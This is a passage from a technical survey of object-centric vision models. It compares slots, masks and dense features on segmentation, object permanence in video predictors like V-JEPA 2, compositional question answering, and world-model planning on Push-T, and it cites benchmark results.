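| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

The last column gives their headline results. When the label did not guide the choice of mask, masks still helped on three of the tests but made ImageNet-9 results worse than using the whole image. Another of their comparisons gives 23.5% for ImageNet-D without masks, but the gain from masks is large against either baseline. When the label did guide the choice, HQES masks also beat FT-DINOSAUR masks on all four tests.

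In a separate test beforehand, the two ways of choosing were almost equally good at telling main objects from background, scoring 90.1% and 89.6%, where guessing would score 50%. That test evidently did not predict how well they would work when the surroundings were misleading.

OCCAM can also help diagnose a dataset. CLIP is 15 points less accurate on photographs of animals in unusual places than on photographs of the same species in familiar ones. With the background greyed out, the gap is still 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs taken in unusual places are probably harder for reasons besides the background.

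OCCAM supports the slot advocates' claim that separate representations of objects are valuable by showing one case where they are. It also supports their opponents' doubts about special object modules, since an ordinary encoder can represent each object once the image has been divided.

### From a mask to something a predictor can use

A mask marks which pixels belong to an object but does not describe the object's colour, its speed or how it will move when something hits it. Manasyan and colleagues make a similar point about SAM2, which tracks objects, whereas SlotContrast finds them and learns representations of them at the same time. They still found that SAM2 tracked better, scoring 46.3 on the YouTube videos when given SlotContrast's masks for the first frame, against 38.0 for SlotContrast. SAM2 did poorly on objects that appeared later, with an mBO of 7.8, but a system could rerun a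 segmentation model on later frames, which this test did not do.

The objection is strong against masks alone but weaker against OCCAM, which produces a vector for each object. That vector is still a poor state for a world model. Cropping and enlarging the cube discards its position and apparent size, although a designer could add both back from the mask. The system also has to match each object's vectors across frames and run the encoder once per object. Training CLIP on captions also does little to make it represent motion.

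Slots are easier to pass to a predictor than masks. Manasyan and colleagues trained SlotFormer on their slots to predict ten frames of each MOVi-C video from the preceding 14. The masks decoded from its predictions scored 63.8, compared with 50.7 when the slots came from a model trained only to reconstruct features. On MOVi-E, where the camera moves, the scores were nearly the same, at 70.5 and 70.6. More consistent slots can make prediction easier, but the experiment compared two kinds of slots and did not test vectors made from masks.

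Goswami and colleagues' robot system uses its segmentation model only to train the slots, and the predictor then works with the slots. Because the predictor receives all the objects, the system avoids OCCAM's difficulty of choosing one mask, but someone still has to decide which objects get a slot.

### Strengthening binding inside the network

Another option is to make ordinary features bind better, so that a network needs no slots or masks when it runs. SlotContrast provides some evidence that a training objective can do this. It has a small network between the frozen DINOv2 features and the slots that adjusts each patch's features. The main directions of variation in the frozen features grouped people with people and heads with heads, but after training they distinguished one person from another. Adjusting the features raised FG-ARI from 33.7 to 38.0 on YouTube videos and from 75.3 to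 82.9 on MOVi-E, but only from 68.4 to 69.3 on MOVi-C, where most objects in a scene belong to different categories.

FT-DINOSAUR also trains the transformer itself, together with the slots. Seitzer and colleagues tried this in 2022 and found that the slots stopped focusing on objects, so the later success probably depends on the training recipe. In both models the training signal passes through slots, so it is unclear whether a similar objective would work without them. Haputhanthri and colleagues' 2026 training on pointing uses no slots, but it needs the coordinates of objects.

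Synchrony offers a way to bind features by changing the neurons. The idea comes from neuroscience: neurons that describe the same object fire in rhythm. "Red" and "cube" would share one rhythm and "blue" and "ball" another, which resolves the ambiguity without giving either object its own vector. The Kuramoto model describes how such rhythms can align. Each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ that changes at the rate

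ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is its natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. Take two oscillators with the same natural speed and phases of 0° and 60°. If J is positive, they turn towards each other until their phases match. If it is negative, they turn apart until they are opposite. A network that learns positive connections within objects and negative ones between them can therefore separate a cube from a ball by phase.

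Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built this into neural networks under the name AKOrN. Each neuron is a vector of length one that a layer updates several times:

xᵢ ← normalize(xᵢ + γ[Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)]).

Ωᵢ makes the vector rotate by itself, cᵢ pulls it in a direction that depends on the image, and γ sets the size of the step. Proj keeps only the part of the pull that turns the vector. The connections J can come from attention, so the design can fit into a transformer-like network. The layer passes on the lengths of weighted sums of the vectors, in which aligned vectors add up and opposed ones cancel.

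They tested AKOrN on CLEVRTex, a set of synthetic scenes of solids with patterned surfaces, and on two harder variants. The table gives FG-ARI, with a strong slot model, ISA-TS, for comparison:

| Model | CLEVRTex | Unfamiliar shapes and textures | Camouflaged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 62.4 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| ISA-TS | 92.9 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| AKOrN | 88.5 | 87.7 | 77.0 |

AKOrN is clearly better than basic Slot Attention and competitive with newer slot models, though weaker than the best of them when objects blend into the background. Its mBO on CLEVRTex was 59.7, while the highest reported for a slot model was 68.7. These scenes are synthetic, and Miyato and colleagues note that earlier synchrony-based networks had struggled with natural images.

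In *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025) object that AKOrN mixes two kinds of coupling, and they derive a cleaner way to connect oscillators with ordinary neurons. In their account, ordinary neurons represent how strongly a feature is present, and oscillators control how information is exchanged. They show that the oscillators can act as a small correction to the connection weights between ordinary neurons. This division of roles resembles the split between features and a binding signal in Li and colleagues' patch tokens, but the work is a theoretical result about memory networks, not a test on objects.

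Synchrony is based on the idea, shared by advocates of slots, that ordinary neurons may need a dedicated mechanism for binding. Like the emergent approach, it leaves objects distributed across the network. The number of objects need not be fixed in advance, but listing them requires grouping the neurons that point in the same direction.

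## Whether video models keep track of hidden objects

Suppose a ball rolls behind a box. The next frame shows only the box, just as it would if there had never been a ball, but a model should predict that a ball will come out on the other side only if one went in. A state that contains everything needed to predict the future must therefore include the ball even while no patch shows it. Psychologists use the term object permanence for the understanding that hidden objects still exist. A robot needs it whenever its arm blocks its view of the cup it is reaching for.

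Infants can't describe what they expect, so psychologists show them two scenes that are alike except that one contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, it has presumably violated an expectation. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) cites evidence that infants represent hidden objects by 3.5 months of age. Researchers run the same test on video models, but measure prediction error, which they call surprise, instead of looking time.

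### Surprise in V-JEPA

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, provided the main evidence that a model can learn such expectations without built-in objects. They tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta that has no slots. It divides a clip of about three seconds into patches that each span two frames. During training, large blocks of the picture are missing for the whole clip. An encoder E processes the visible patches, and a predictor P estimates the features of the missing ones. A second encoder Ē, whose weights are a running average of E's, processes the complete clip and supplies the targets:

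loss = ‖P(E(visible patches)) − Ē(missing patches)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Because the targets are features instead of pixels, the encoder can discard details that are impossible to predict.

To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues gave the trained model the first few frames of a window, had it predict the features of the rest, and calculated the same difference. They averaged this difference over each video and counted the video with the higher average in each pair as the impossible one. V-JEPA was correct for 98% of pairs in IntPhys and 66% in GRASP, which both use computer-generated scenes, and for 62% in InfLevel, which uses real footage. Guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models scored only marginally better than untrained networks, but the language models were tested differently, by having them answer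 a question in words.

A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 86% on object permanence in IntPhys, 71% in GRASP and 72% in InfLevel, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on the rule that solid objects can't pass through each other. A model trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network does not need a hardwired concept of objects to acquire intuitive physics.

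These results show that V-JEPA's predictions are sensitive to impossible events, but they are weaker evidence that it remembers hidden objects. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames separately for most properties to get the best score. When they used the same number throughout, two frames worked well, and a model given only two frames has little to remember. They suggest that a model may carry a ball visible in the latest frame over into its prediction, but may struggle with one that appeared early in the context and then went out of sight. They left this for further experiments.

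A model could also show surprise without representing objects, because an object that vanishes or jumps produces unusual motion in the image. The conference abstract *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) tested this by flipping videos and playing them backwards. A mirror image is as plausible as the original, but an upside-down video violates gravity. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirror images, as it should if the model has learned physics. On IntPhys, the pattern was the opposite. Some rolling balls look equally plausible in reverse, which could explain the lack of surprise at reversed videos but not the surprise at mirror images.

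### Comparing a prediction with two possible worlds

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined the predictor's output for the hidden region directly. They used V-JEPA 2, the successor that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, introduced for understanding, prediction and planning. It also predicts the features of missing patches. Their test, which they call a belief probe, has four steps:

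1. Render two videos of a ball moving along a row. They are identical up to a certain frame, after which the ball continues in one and is gone from the other.
2. Remove the patches along the ball's path from that frame on. What remains is the same in both videos.
3. Give the remaining patches to the frozen encoder and have the frozen predictor estimate the missing features, ẑ.
4. Encode both complete videos, which gives z_present and z_absent for the missing patches, and check which of the two is closer to ẑ at the place where the ball should be.

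Information about the ball can reach ẑ only through the frames in which the ball was visible. Each time step lasts 0.27 seconds. The score is the share of 60 scenes in which ẑ is closer to z_present. The scenes vary in the size of the ball and the number of other moving objects.

A predictor without memory might not score 0.5, because filling the gap with background brings ẑ closer to z_absent. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a control in which they removed the same patches but never drew a ball. They also calculated what a model would score if it copied the features from the last frame in which the ball was visible.

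The table gives the results for ViT-H, the middle of the three sizes they tested.

| Scene | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 0.80 s | 1.07 s | 1.33 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Control for moving ball | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, most of the frame also hidden | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
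| Control for stationary ball | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The moving ball disappeared from the prediction within 0.3 seconds. The smaller model's score fell from 0.58 to 0.00 over the same step and the larger model's fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so a bigger model did not solve the problem. The size of the ball made no difference.

ViT-H does better with stationary balls, which read as present in 41% of scenes on average from 0.53 seconds on, compared with 16% and 13% for the other two model sizes. All three models retain less than a copy of the last visible features, which would give 97% to 98%.

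### What heavier masking changes

V-JEPA 2 may do badly partly because the test differs from its training. Training removes blocks for the whole clip and leaves only about a tenth of the frame visible. The main test removes the ball's path partway through and leaves everything else in view.

Xie and Alanwar first made the test more like training by hiding a block of the picture throughout the clip and letting the ball roll into it after 2.1 seconds in view. ViT-H scored 0.52 at 0.27 seconds after the ball entered, and never above 0.30 after that. They then also hid a random 90% of the rest of the frame, apart from the ball's approach. With this change, ViT-H kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds (third row of the table). The control for this version scored 0.70 at first and 0.02 afterwards, so bias explains little of the retention. The other two model sizes still lost the ball within 0.3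 seconds.

The researchers suspect that the predictor fills a gap from neighbouring patches at the same instant when it can, and uses the past only when it has few such neighbours. This fits another of their tests, in which they left the last four frames of the ball's path visible, with the ball back in view. A model that connected the two sightings should place the ball in the gap between them, but only the last step before the ball reappeared changed, from 0.00 to 0.15. However, predictors they trained on synthetic scenes with whole-clip masks alone learned to keep track of a moving ball for 1.6 seconds, so this kind of mask cannot be the whole explanation.

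### The trace that remains

A score of 0.00 means that the prediction is always closer to the world without the ball. It does not mean that the ball has left no trace. To measure how much remains, Xie and Alanwar projected the prediction onto the line between the two worlds:

α = (ẑ − z_absent)·(z_present − z_absent) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖².

α is 1 for the world with the ball and 0 for the world without it. For a moving ball after 0.53 seconds, α was 0.43 in ViT-H's prediction, 0.14 in the control and 0.87 in the copy of the last view. The prediction was 0.29 above the control and the copy was 0.73 above it, so the prediction retained about 40% of the signal. The signal faded slowly, and α was still 0.33 after 2.93 seconds, but it stayed below the halfway point.

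V-JEPA 2's predictions keep information about a hidden ball, but they soon stop representing it the way the encoder represents a visible one. A probe trained on the predictor's own output distinguished scenes with a ball from control scenes almost perfectly at every delay. A probe trained on the encoder's features, which detects the ball in the form it takes when visible, found the moving ball in 22% of ViT-H's predictions after 0.27 seconds and in none after 1.07 seconds. The first result alone isn't enough to establish object permanence, because whether the model has it also depends partly on what will use the prediction.

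### Objects inside containers

The encoder detects a visible ball perfectly, even when its radius is only four pixels, but this is evidence of perception rather than memory. A better test of memory uses an opaque box that closes over the ball and then either stays put or moves away. For the remaining 3.5 seconds, a linear probe on the encoder's features for the box was 91% to 100% accurate at detecting whether the box contained a ball. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so the features for the closed box can draw on earlier frames.

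The predictor made almost no use of this information. When the box opened after 0.53 to 2.93 seconds, its predictions indicated that the ball was present in at most 5% of scenes with a moving box and at most 17% with a stationary one. In these synthetic scenes, the object is therefore lost in the predictor. When Xie and Alanwar added a coin to real footage of an open palm, the coin could be detected from the encoder's features with 75% to 89% accuracy, but only 56% to 59% once the hand closed. In this real footage the encoder itself loses the object, so the synthetic result may not carry over to real video.

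They also adapted the test to two other kinds of model. VideoMAE reconstructs missing pixels, and its large version kept only the largest ball, for 0.3 seconds. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1-4B turns video into discrete tokens and predicts the next ones, so they measured how much higher a likelihood it assigned, when the box opened, to tokens showing the ball than to tokens showing an empty box. They then subtracted the same difference for a control scene.

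Whether Cosmos seemed to keep track of a ball in a moving box depended on the control. It seemed to do so when the control was a box that had never contained a ball, with a difference of 20.1 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of likelihood. In a second control, a ball left the frame as the box closed. Against this control, the difference was −2.7 nats after 1.07 seconds and −10.3 after 2.13 seconds. Cosmos evidently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene without connecting it to the box. With a stationary box, the advantage over the second control was 20.7 and 18.7 nats, so Cosmos can keep track of a hidden ball that stays where it was. The test ran Cosmos below its training resolution and used only 30 scenes per condition.

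### What extra training installs

Because the encoder retained information about the box's contents, Xie and Alanwar tried to train the predictor to use it. They froze the encoder and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Afterwards, the predictor represented the ball as present in every scene, whether or not the box had moved, while scores for the controls stayed at or near zero. With backgrounds from natural video, the scores were between 0.85 and 0.97.

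The near-perfect result is unsurprising because the same program generated the training and test scenes. Xie and Alanwar say the predictor learned a prior, a default assumption that hidden objects persist. In a version of the main test where the last frames showed an empty path, the trained predictor still placed the ball in the gap for 1.6 seconds, so it had not learned to revise that assumption when the frames contradicted it.

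The same training raised ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. It would be natural to credit the new belief about containers, but training without the container task did just as well. Three further kinds of training, all without that task, separated the possible causes:

| Objects in the extra training | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise over several contexts | Hidden moving ball at 1.07 s |
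|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Moving normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Standing still | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Jumping to a random place in every frame | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

Training on scenes without motion raised the two-frame score nearly as much as training on scenes with normal motion, but the model remained poor at keeping a moving ball. Even training on scenes in which no object persisted from one frame to the next raised the score by 4.5 points, probably because the model became more used to computer-generated images. Under the second scoring rule, still objects no longer had an advantage over jumping ones. None of these models kept a ball in a closed box in more than 30% of scenes.

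Xie and Alanwar trained both encoder and predictor on videos of hands that closed over a coin, hands that closed after the coin had been removed, and empty hands. The resulting models distinguished the three cases without error on eight new events from one dataset, but their IntPhys scores fell to 27% and 31%, well below chance.

A higher score on a violation-of-expectation benchmark therefore does not by itself show that a model has become better at remembering hidden objects. Researchers would also need to check what the model predicts for the hidden region and compare it with a control model trained on similar images without the relevant events. Garrido and colleagues reported 98% for an earlier model with a more favourable choice of context, and Xie and Alanwar's version of the scoring rule did not reproduce published results. Xie and Alanwar's findings therefore cast doubt on what the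 score measures but do not refute the 98% result.

The belief probe has a similar weakness. The model trained on jumping objects kept a moving ball in 58% of scenes after about a second, although nothing in its training persisted except the background. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish learned persistence from adaptation to their rendered scenes. The test is more informative about the original models, which had no such training.

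They also did not test V-JEPA 2.1, whose training loss covers visible patches as well as missing ones, or V-JEPA 2-AC, the one meant for planning, whose predictor takes a robot's actions into account. The weakness does not seem inherent in predicting features, because 16,000 more training steps with whole-clip masks on natural video let the smallest model keep track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, though it still lost track of most stationary balls.

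### Other tests of remembered location

Two recent results seem to contradict this picture, but both come from tests that reward inferring a hidden region from the visible patches. A predictor that fills gaps from their surroundings could do well on these tests and still lose track of a ball that has rolled out of sight. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) hid a continuous region of the input and had V-JEPA 2's predictor complete the features, which gave 96.9% accuracy on its test task. Filling in the pixels with a masked autoencoder and encoding the result gave 81.9%. *PhiJEPA* (2026) compares completed features with those of the unobstructed scene when something blocks the object a robot has to move. Its predictor reached a similarity of 0.897, while the best alternative reached 0.825.

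In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied objects that leave the view because the camera turns away. They gave ten frozen models video of indoor scenes and trained a probe to predict the direction of an object that was visible earlier. The average error was 33° for Fast3R, a model for 3D reconstruction, 36° for VideoMAE, 45° for V-JEPA 2 and 65° for DINOv2. Fast3R may have had an advantage because its training data included some of the test scenes.

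VideoMAE did well here but failed almost completely in the belief probe. The two studies measure different things. Yin and colleagues' probe reads features computed from the whole video, including the frames that show the object, so it can combine the object's old location with the camera's movement. Models whose features revealed the camera's position more accurately also tended to locate objects better (rank correlation 0.76). The belief probe checks whether the model's own prediction contains the object. An encoder can retain information that the predictor doesn't use, as with V-JEPA 2 and the box.

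Zhang and colleagues tested object permanence in video-generating models. In one of their 150 types of scene, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and reopen. The model is given the first half of the video and must generate the rest, which requires keeping track of which object is in which box. They trained a 16-billion-parameter model on such scenes, and human raters preferred its results to those of the three other models that continue a given video. It ranked third of the 14 models tested, behind two commercial systems. These rankings only compare the models with each other and don't measure how often any of them kept the right object in the right box.

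### Whether slots do better under occlusion

Slots seem well suited to this problem, since a vector reserved for the ball could stay unchanged while the ball is out of sight. In practice, slots often move to something else, as VideoSAUR's did, and the SlotContrast paper lists long, complete occlusions as an open problem.

*iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the averaging step in Slot Attention. Suppose a slot has a share of 0.9 in each of four patches that show a ball. When a box covers the ball, the slot's share of each patch might drop to 0.01. But the algorithm divides these shares by their sum, so each patch has a weight of one quarter in both cases. The slot then receives a full-strength update from patches that show the box, which overwrites its description of the ball.

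The iSEE model adds three things to SlotContrast. First, it compares the attention a slot receives with the highest value that slot has received before. In this example, the ratio falls to about 0.01, so the model stops updating the slot's appearance until the attention recovers. Second, it stores appearance and position separately, using 60 numbers for appearance and four for position, so that it can freeze one while changing the other. Third, a small network follows whatever now occupies the object's last visible position, such as a cone covering the object, and moves the slot's position along with it. This network learns only from where objects reappear, so it needs no labels.

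Paudel and colleagues tested iSEE on LA-CATER, a set of synthetic videos in which cones cover an object and sometimes carry it away. With a fixed camera, the object returned to its original slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. For occlusions longer than about four seconds, the figures were 78% and 24%. They also scored how often the predicted location overlapped sufficiently with the hidden object's true one, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

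| Model | Behind another object | Inside a still container | Carried by a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| iSEE's slot left at its last visible position | 57.8 | 56.8 | 41.9 |
| iSEE | 80.5 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| RAM, a tracker trained with labels | 73.8 | 86.7 | 81.0 |

SlotContrast does far worse than a baseline that leaves each slot where it was, much as V-JEPA 2 does worse than a copy of the last view. So slots alone don't produce object permanence. Adding only the rule for freezing slots, which has no learned parameters, raised the share of objects that returned to their original slot from 32% to 78%. Most of the improvement in location came from the network that tracks hidden positions, which raised the average score over all hidden frames from 30.1 to 80.9.

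Slots still have a practical advantage for tracking hidden objects, because they give a designer a single vector to freeze. However, training can evidently make a dense model's predictor track hidden objects too. It is unclear which approach works better, because Xie and Alanwar tested no slot models and Paudel and colleagues did not compare iSEE with V-JEPA 2.

iSEE is also much less reliable outside scenes with a fixed camera. When the camera moved, its location scores fell to between 46 and 54. In real driving videos, cars returned to their original slot after 48% of occlusions, compared with 29% for SlotContrast and 87% for RAM. It can't follow an object that had no proper slot before it disappeared, and a hidden object's slot can attach itself to another object that looks similar. Three identical cups changing places would be a hard case for it.

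## Whether slots improve generalization and planning at equal cost

Advocates also expect slots to help with tasks in which every object is visible, such as recognizing an unfamiliar kind of object or planning how to push one. A fair test is difficult because slots change how much computation a model needs as well as its structure. A network that processes seven vectors per image needs far less computation than one that processes 256, but training the encoder that produces those seven vectors also takes computation.

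### Questions about unfamiliar objects

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models answer questions about objects whose combination of properties was missing from training. They rendered scenes in the style of the CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C datasets. In their CLEVRTex scenes, each object has a shape, size and material, which allows 192 possible objects. A model might see small wooden cubes and large wooden balls in training, but large wooden cubes only in the test. They held back 20% of the possible objects for testing and trained models on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard). On Super-CLEVR these shares proved too easy, so they used 10%, 5% and 1%.

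Wiedemer and colleagues tested new pairings of familiar objects, but here the new combination is of properties within a single object. Slot Attention separates the cube from the ball but has no mechanism for separating the cube's size from its material, so the usual argument for slots does not directly predict an advantage.

The dense models represent each image with 256 patch tokens from a frozen DINOv2. The slot models use DINOSAURv2, which applies the DINOSAUR method to the same features and produces seven slots. Together, the slots contain 1,792 numbers, less than 2% of the 98,304 in the patch tokens. A transformer takes either representation and a question as input and selects an answer, such as "yes", "3" or the name of a material. Kapl and colleagues trained a two-layer and a five-layer version of this transformer. The table gives accuracy on unfamiliar objects, and the change in percentage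 points when slots replace patch tokens.

| Scenes and difficulty | Patches, small network | Change with slots | Patches, larger network | Change with slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | 85.4% | −2.9 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | 70.3% | +3.0 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | 55.4% | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9% | −0.3 | 68.1% | −3.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0% | +1.6 | 63.0% | −2.2 |
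| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7% | +1.2 | 51.7% | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5% | +1.0 | 60.0% | −0.8 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6% | +1.1 | 56.0% | −0.4 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4% | +1.6 | 54.0% | 0.0 |

With the small network, slots gained between 5.6 and 12.3 points on CLEVRTex but less than two points on the other datasets. With the larger network, most of the advantage disappeared, and patches did better in all three easy settings. Slots built on SigLIP2, another pretrained encoder, followed the same pattern.

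Dividing the scene correctly is also not enough for generalization. Kapl and colleagues gave one question-answering network the true properties of every visible object instead of an image. It answered questions about unfamiliar CLEVRTex objects almost perfectly after easy training, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after hard training. Since its object information was correct, the remaining errors must come from what it learned to do with that information.

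### What counts as equal cost

Slots might do better partly because the network has fewer vectors to read. To test this, Kapl and colleagues added a trainable attention layer that compressed DINOv2's 256 tokens into seven. Slots beat this version on CLEVRTex by 8 to 17 points with the small network and by about 2 to 5 points with the larger one. On the other two datasets, slots' lead was 1 to 3 points with the small network and between −0.6 and +1.3 points with the larger one. Grouping the tokens into seven clusters with k-means did much worse than slots, so having few vectors is not enough by itself.

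They also compared models at equal amounts of computation in the answering network. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, patch-based models needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best slot result, and scored 3.5 points higher with three times as much. On the hard version, they still scored below the best slot result with three times the computation.

These figures leave out the compute used to train the slots. Kapl and colleagues trained a separate slot encoder on the images of every training set before introducing any questions, but left DINOv2 unchanged. The slot encoders therefore had an extra chance to adapt to the rendered scenes, much as extra training on computer-generated video raised V-JEPA 2's scores for reasons unrelated to object permanence. A good control would train another kind of compressor on the same images. Kapl and colleagues tried this by replacing Slot Attention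 with ordinary cross-attention and got poor results, but they acknowledge that it may have needed more tuning.

Slots had a clear advantage when training data were scarce. Kapl and colleagues varied the number of training images from 1,024 to 40,000 on the easy version of MOVi-C. With the small network, slots generalized better than patches at every training set size. With the larger network, patches overtook slots only at 40,000 images. The variety of objects mattered more than the number of images, since nearly every model did at least as well with 16,384 images from the easy version as with 40,000 from the medium version.

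*Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team, compared more kinds of representation but did not withhold combinations of properties from training. It trained 684 answering networks on 15 types of representation, using three synthetic datasets and two sets of photographs. Pretrained models such as DINOv2 did about as well as the best slot models without fine-tuning, but they typically needed more computation and a larger answering network. DINOSAURv2 performed about as well as DINOv2 with much less downstream computation. The same pattern held for photographs, for which the 2026 benchmark has no results. In both studies, slots made information about objects easier to extract, which mattered less when the network extracting it was larger.

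### Planning with patches, slots or a single vector

Predicting the effects of actions is a harder test than answering questions about a still image. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner that has no slots. A frozen DINOv2 encodes each frame as patch tokens, z. A transformer predicts the next frame's tokens from several past frames and the agent's actions, and training minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual tokens. To set a task, the user supplies an image of the desired outcome. The planner encodes it as z_goal and looks for actions that minimize

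cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖²,

where ẑ_T is the predicted state after the last action.

The planner starts with random action sequences. It uses the model to predict the result of each, keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, and draws new ones similar to them. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* uses 300 sequences per round, keeps 30 and runs 30 rounds, so each plan requires predicting the results of 9,000 sequences. The compute needed for planning therefore depends heavily on the compute needed for each prediction.

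Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM in six environments, including one with a rope and one with a pile of small particles, neither of which divides naturally into a short list of objects. Most comparisons with slots use another of the six, Push-T, in which a round agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced LeWM, which represents the whole frame with one vector and trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels, without pretrained features. C-JEPA, the model in *Causal-JEPA*, uses slots. On Push-T, it has four slots, one token for the action and one for proprioception (the agent's own measurements of its position or motion). Together these contain 768 numbers per frame, or 1.02% of the 75,264 in DINO-WM's patch tokens.

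### Hiding whole objects during training

A predictor that receives slots may learn only that each object tends to keep moving as it did before, and overlook collisions. To prevent this, *Causal-JEPA* hides some objects' slots throughout the recent past, except at the earliest time step, t₀. In place of slot i at a later time τ, the predictor receives

z̃ᵢ,τ = φ(zᵢ,t₀) + e_τ,

where φ is a learned linear map and e_τ is a learned vector that includes the time. The first term tells the predictor which object is missing without telling it where the object has gone. Suppose the ball's slot is missing and the cube suddenly starts to slide. The predictor can reduce its error by inferring that the ball hit the cube. Training also requires it to predict all the slots in future frames.

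The researchers tested this on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions such as what would have happened if one object had been absent. With seven VideoSAUR slots and none hidden during training, the model answered 47.7% of these counterfactual questions correctly. Hiding four of the seven slots raised this to 68.8%. With SAVi slots, hiding two worked best, raising accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, while hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

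This gain comes from the masking, because both versions had slots. The comparison includes no model without slots, since the question-answering network requires them as input. Masking whole objects requires dividing the input into objects, but a segmentation model could in principle do that too.

On Push-T, the comparison with patches is direct, because every model starts from the same frozen DINOv2 features:

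| Predictor and its input | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patch tokens | 91.33% |
| DINO-WM's predictor, slots | 60.67% |
| C-JEPA's predictor, slots, no hidden objects | 76.00% |
| C-JEPA's predictor, slots, one hidden object | 88.67% |

Replacing patches with slots and changing nothing else lowered the success rate by more than 30 points. A different predictor recovered half of that drop, and masking recovered most of the rest. Judging by the percentages, each figure probably covers three runs of 50 episodes, which would make the remaining gap of 2.66 points a difference of four episodes out of 150. So C-JEPA roughly matches DINO-WM's success rate but does not improve on it.

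However, it plans 8.6 times as fast, taking 673 seconds for 50 episodes on one graphics processor, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so using six tokens instead of 196 patches reduces the number of pairs from 38,416 to 36. The speedup is far smaller than that reduction because attention is only part of the computation.

### Better slots and fewer aids

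On Push-T, VideoSAUR's slots split objects and mixed them with the background, so C-JEPA's success is hard to attribute to a clean division into objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* replaced them with SlotContrast slots to build SlotContrast-WM. This model uses C-JEPA's predictor but normally hides no objects and receives no proprioception.

To test whether better slots lead to better plans, the researchers saved the SlotContrast encoder at several stages of its training and trained a world model on each version. On Push-T, planning success rose with both measures of slot quality (correlation 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO), then levelled off once the slots were good. In a second environment, where a robot arm moves a cube, planning success levelled off early. The large arm dominates both scores there, so they are a poor measure of whether the model has a good slot for the small cube.

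The correlation does not prove that cleaner slots caused the better plans, because further training may improve more than the division into objects. It also seems to conflict with the finding of Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues that segmentation scores poorly predict question-answering accuracy. However, they compared slot models with different designs, while this correlation comes from a single design at different stages of training. A score could track progress within one design and still be a poor guide for choosing between designs.

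The method of planning gives one reason why consistent slots should matter. SlotContrast-WM compares each predicted slot with the same slot in the goal image:

cost = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − zₖ,goal‖².

If the agent and the block swapped slots along the way, the cost would be high even if both had reached their goals. With VideoSAUR's less stable slots, C-JEPA has to find the best matching between predicted and goal slots at every planning step.

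The researchers then tested hidden objects and proprioception with both kinds of slots. The table gives success on Push-T:

| Slots | Proprioception | No hidden objects | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
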